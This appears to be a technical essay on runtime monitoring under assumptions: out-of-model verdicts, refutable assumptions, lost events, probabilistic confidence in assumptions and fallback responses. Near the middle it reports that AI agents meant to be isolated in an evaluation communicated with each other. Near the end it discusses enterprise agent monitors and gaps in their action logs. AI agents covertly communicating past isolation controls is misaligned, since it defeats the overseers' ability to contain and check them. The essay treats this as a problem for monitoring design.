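If an assumption is false, a verdict that relies on it can be wrong. One example is the assumption that the server hangs when a second request arrives before it has acknowledged the first. Under this assumption, the monitor for "every request is eventually acknowledged" reports a violation after *req, req*. Suppose an upgrade now lets the server queue requests, and the third event is *ack*. If the server keeps acknowledging requests, the run meets the requirement despite the reported violation.

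The acknowledgement also contradicts the assumption, which allows no *ack* after *req, req*. A monitor with belief sets therefore changes its verdict to out-of-model at the third event, but one that stops reading at its first verdict never retracts the false alarm. Cimatti and colleagues call their definite verdicts "conditionally true" and "conditionally false" for this reason.

### Which false assumptions a monitor can notice

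With a complete record, a monitor can detect that the assumption A is false only when the log is no longer in Pref(A), the set of prefixes that A allows. Whether this ever happens depends on the kind of assumption.

If A is a safety property, every run outside A has a prefix that A does not allow. Since a verdict can be wrong only on a run outside A, a monitor that keeps reading will eventually withdraw every wrong verdict. The assumption about the hanging server is a safety property, because a run breaks it only when an acknowledgement follows two requests that had no acknowledgement between them. The monitor may withdraw a wrong verdict late, because that acknowledgement could be the third event or come thousands of events later.

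If A is a liveness property, no finite log can refute it, as Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç note in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*. In the earlier example, the assumption is that the process may fail to start but never stops sending heartbeats once it has started. Under this assumption, the monitor for GF heartbeat outputs true after the first heartbeat. If the process crashes a minute later, the verdict is wrong, but the monitor keeps outputting true because another heartbeat could still follow any period of silence.

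Adding a deadline makes such an assumption refutable. Suppose the engineer assumes that each heartbeat follows the previous one within ten steps. The monitor can still output true at the first heartbeat, but it now outputs out-of-model if any heartbeat is followed by ten silent steps. But the new assumption can fail when the old one holds. If a heartbeat comes at the eleventh step, for example, the out-of-model verdict shows only that the process was late.

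Many assumptions have one part that a monitor can refute and another that it can't. Suppose an engineer assumes that every session ends and never resumes. A monitor can refute this if it sees a session resume, but not if a session goes on forever, because at any point the session could still end later. If the engineer instead assumes that every session ends within a fixed number of steps and never resumes, the monitor can refute both parts.

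### Assumptions computed from the requirement

Of Henzinger and Sarac's three constructions, the safety and co-safety ones always produce liveness assumptions, which allow at least one continuation of every log. The safety construction excludes only violations that have no bad prefix. If a log is a bad prefix, the construction therefore allows all its continuations. If it is not, some continuation satisfies the requirement, and the construction allows that one. The same argument with satisfaction and violation swapped covers the co-safety construction.

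The two constructions lead to opposite verdicts in the example (backup ∨ GF backup) ∧ X log, and no later event can refute either assumption. If one monitor were built from each construction, their verdicts would differ forever, and nobody could tell from the log which was right.

A log can sometimes refute the assumption that pruning produces. In the reboot example, this assumption is (¬ack) U req, so an acknowledgement before the first request refutes it. In general, the logs that refute a pruned assumption are exactly the ugly prefixes. This follows from the construction, although the paper does not state it. So the monitor outputs out-of-model exactly where Ferrando and Cardoso's monitor would stop.

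A run with neither requests nor acknowledgements also violates (¬ack) U req, but this cannot be detected from any log. The monitor's verdict is still correct in this case. It outputs true at the first reboot, and the requirement holds because there are no requests to answer.

### When the record is incomplete

If the record may be incomplete, an out-of-model verdict shows only that the assumption A or the observation relation R is wrong.

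Suppose the server behaves as assumed and the run is *req, ack, req, ack*, but the channel loses the first acknowledgement. A monitor that assumes a complete record receives *req, req, ack*. It reports a violation at the second event and outputs out-of-model at the third, although the server has broken neither the requirement nor the assumption. If R allows for one lost event, the monitor avoids both mistakes and outputs unknown throughout, but it also fails to detect a server that actually produces *req, req, ack*. The more events a channel may lose, the harder it is to refute a false assumption. Sequence numbers would help by showing whether an event between the two requests is missing.

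Input software can hide a violation even when no data is lost in transit. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) considers components that are guaranteed to behave correctly if their input satisfies an assumption, and adds a monitor that should raise an alarm if it does not. The example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of points, each on its own line with a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version reads number by number and skips line breaks, while the other reads line by line. In both, the monitor receives only the values that the input library passes on.

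| Change in the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| each point also has an altitude | alarm | correct distance, no alarm |
| line breaks disappear | correct distance, no alarm | wrong distance, no alarm |

In the top left case, the program reads an altitude as a time and a time as a latitude, which soon produces impossible values and a stream of alarms. In the bottom right case, the program reads the whole file as one line and uses only the first point. The values it reads are all plausible, so the monitor raises no alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending the input with the number of points, which would expose the loss just as a status report with an event count would.

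They also check in advance that no input satisfying the assumption can trigger an alarm. This rules out false alarms but not missed violations. To find those, they propose computing which inputs break the original assumption but still pass the monitor. They think working out which of those inputs do harm would be harder.

The assumption that several agents are isolated from one another is a safety assumption, so a single message between them refutes it, provided that the record covers the message's route. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in a July evaluation had communicated with one another.

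### Monitoring the assumption beside the requirement

The monitor of Cimatti and colleagues checks the assumption and the requirement together, but its out-of-model verdict does not show which part of the assumption failed. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) uses a separate monitor to identify the failed part. It writes the assumptions about a robot's surroundings as a list of conditions that must hold at every step. Each condition can refer to the current inputs and outputs and to the next inputs. After each step, a solver tests every condition and the monitor returns the ones that failed. This method covers only safety assumptions that concern two neighbouring steps, but it identifies what the recovery software has to repair.

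Other work uses such monitors to detect when a design-time proof no longer applies. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes one that does this by recognising anomalous interactions with the environment. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), the researchers proved a mobile service robot safe under assumptions about its surroundings, then monitored those assumptions in simulation. They report that the robot stayed safe in a larger part of the environment than the assumptions covered, which shows that a violated assumption does not imply a violated requirement.

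The monitor raises fewer needless alarms if the assumption is as weak as possible. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this to a system that contains a neural network. It analyses the rest of the system and computes the weakest assumption on the network's outputs under which the whole system is safe. The method then checks the outputs against this assumption at run time instead of proving that the network satisfies it. An alarm means that the rest of the system could now reach a violation. With a stronger assumption, the monitor might also raise alarms about harmless outputs. To prevent the violation, some component must still block or replace the output before it takes effect.

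### Estimating whether an assumption holds

Some assumptions concern quantities that the monitor cannot observe directly, such as the error of a sensor. For these, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, replace the yes-or-no check with a probability. They study machines with a neural-network controller and proceed in three steps:

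1. Prove that the machine is safe under explicit assumptions, for example that it starts in a suitable state and that its motion and sensors follow the model.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds. Calibrate the monitor on recorded runs, so that an assumption with an estimate of 0.8 holds in about 80 percent of cases.
3. Combine the estimates. The simplest rule multiplies them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is exact if the assumptions are independent and the estimates are right.

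The experiments used two simulated machines. A car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, but the hill was sometimes steeper than assumed. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, but one of its fins got stuck in about a third of the runs. The table shows each monitor's score, which is the probability that it gave a randomly chosen safe case a higher estimate of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

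| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Monitor for the state | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor for the motion and sensors | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chance of safety when an assumption fails | 18% | 6% |

The method works here because, as the last row shows, these machines usually failed once an assumption did, so doubt about the assumptions predicted failure well. Ruchkin and colleagues make this link a formal requirement. If a machine often stays safe when its assumptions are false, a low estimate is only weak evidence of danger.

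High estimates were less reliable. When the researchers tuned the monitors to be more cautious, one of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less so in its predictions of 90 percent or more. They therefore suggest using such estimates as an early warning rather than as the final judgment on safety.

An automaton learned from an agent's runs also needs a statistical check, because new sessions fit it only with some probability, so one session outside it is not surprising. If at most 0.3 percent of sessions should fall outside the automaton, a thousand sessions should contain at most about three on average. Ten or more would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand, so if the monitor observes that many, the agent or its tasks have probably changed.

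### Withdrawing verdicts, falling back and stopping

A monitor that outputs out-of-model should withdraw its earlier definite verdicts, and so should every other monitor that relied on the same assumption. To make this possible, the log should record the assumptions behind each verdict. Withdrawing a verdict does not undo what an operator has already done in response to it, such as restarting the server and dropping its queue.

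Monitoring can continue under a weaker assumption. The original monitor cannot switch to it, because both of its belief sets are empty. Either a second monitor with the weaker assumption has to run alongside it from the start, or a monitor started later has to reread a stored log. The following table compares three monitors for the property "every request is eventually acknowledged". The first assumes that the server hangs and that sessions never resume, and the second assumes only that sessions never resume.

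| Log so far | Both assumptions | Sessions never resume | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| req | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| req, req | false | unknown | unknown |
| req, req, ack | out-of-model | unknown | unknown |
| req, req, ack, ended | out-of-model | true | unknown |

The two monitors differ at the second event, so the operator can see that the first monitor's alarm depends on the additional assumption before anything has refuted that assumption. At the fourth event, the second monitor shows that the alarm was wrong. If the monitor falls back to no assumption at all, as in the last column, nothing can refute its premises, but this requirement is no longer monitorable.

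If a monitor reports which assumption failed, dropping only that one is risky when the same cause can break others. For example, an upgrade that changes how the server queues requests may also let sessions resume. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* leaves such dependencies between assumptions to future work.

Stopping is the safer response when the monitor can't reach a useful verdict under any weaker assumption and a mistake would have serious consequences. For physical machines, where an abrupt stop can be dangerous, Ruchkin and colleagues mention switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre or asking a person for help. For business agents, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the agent, rolls back its actions or escalates to a person when it detects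 a violation.

That monitor has no out-of-model verdict. The paper argues that its record is complete and trustworthy because the event store is append-only and tamper-evident. Those properties protect the events already in the store, but they do not prove that every action was recorded.

The monitor also increases a watchdog counter whenever its verdict is inconclusive. A limit on this counter could prompt an operator to step in when a verdict is overdue. The limit would not help with the crashed heartbeat process, because there the monitor has already output true. Detecting that crash would require a separate timeout on the heartbeats.
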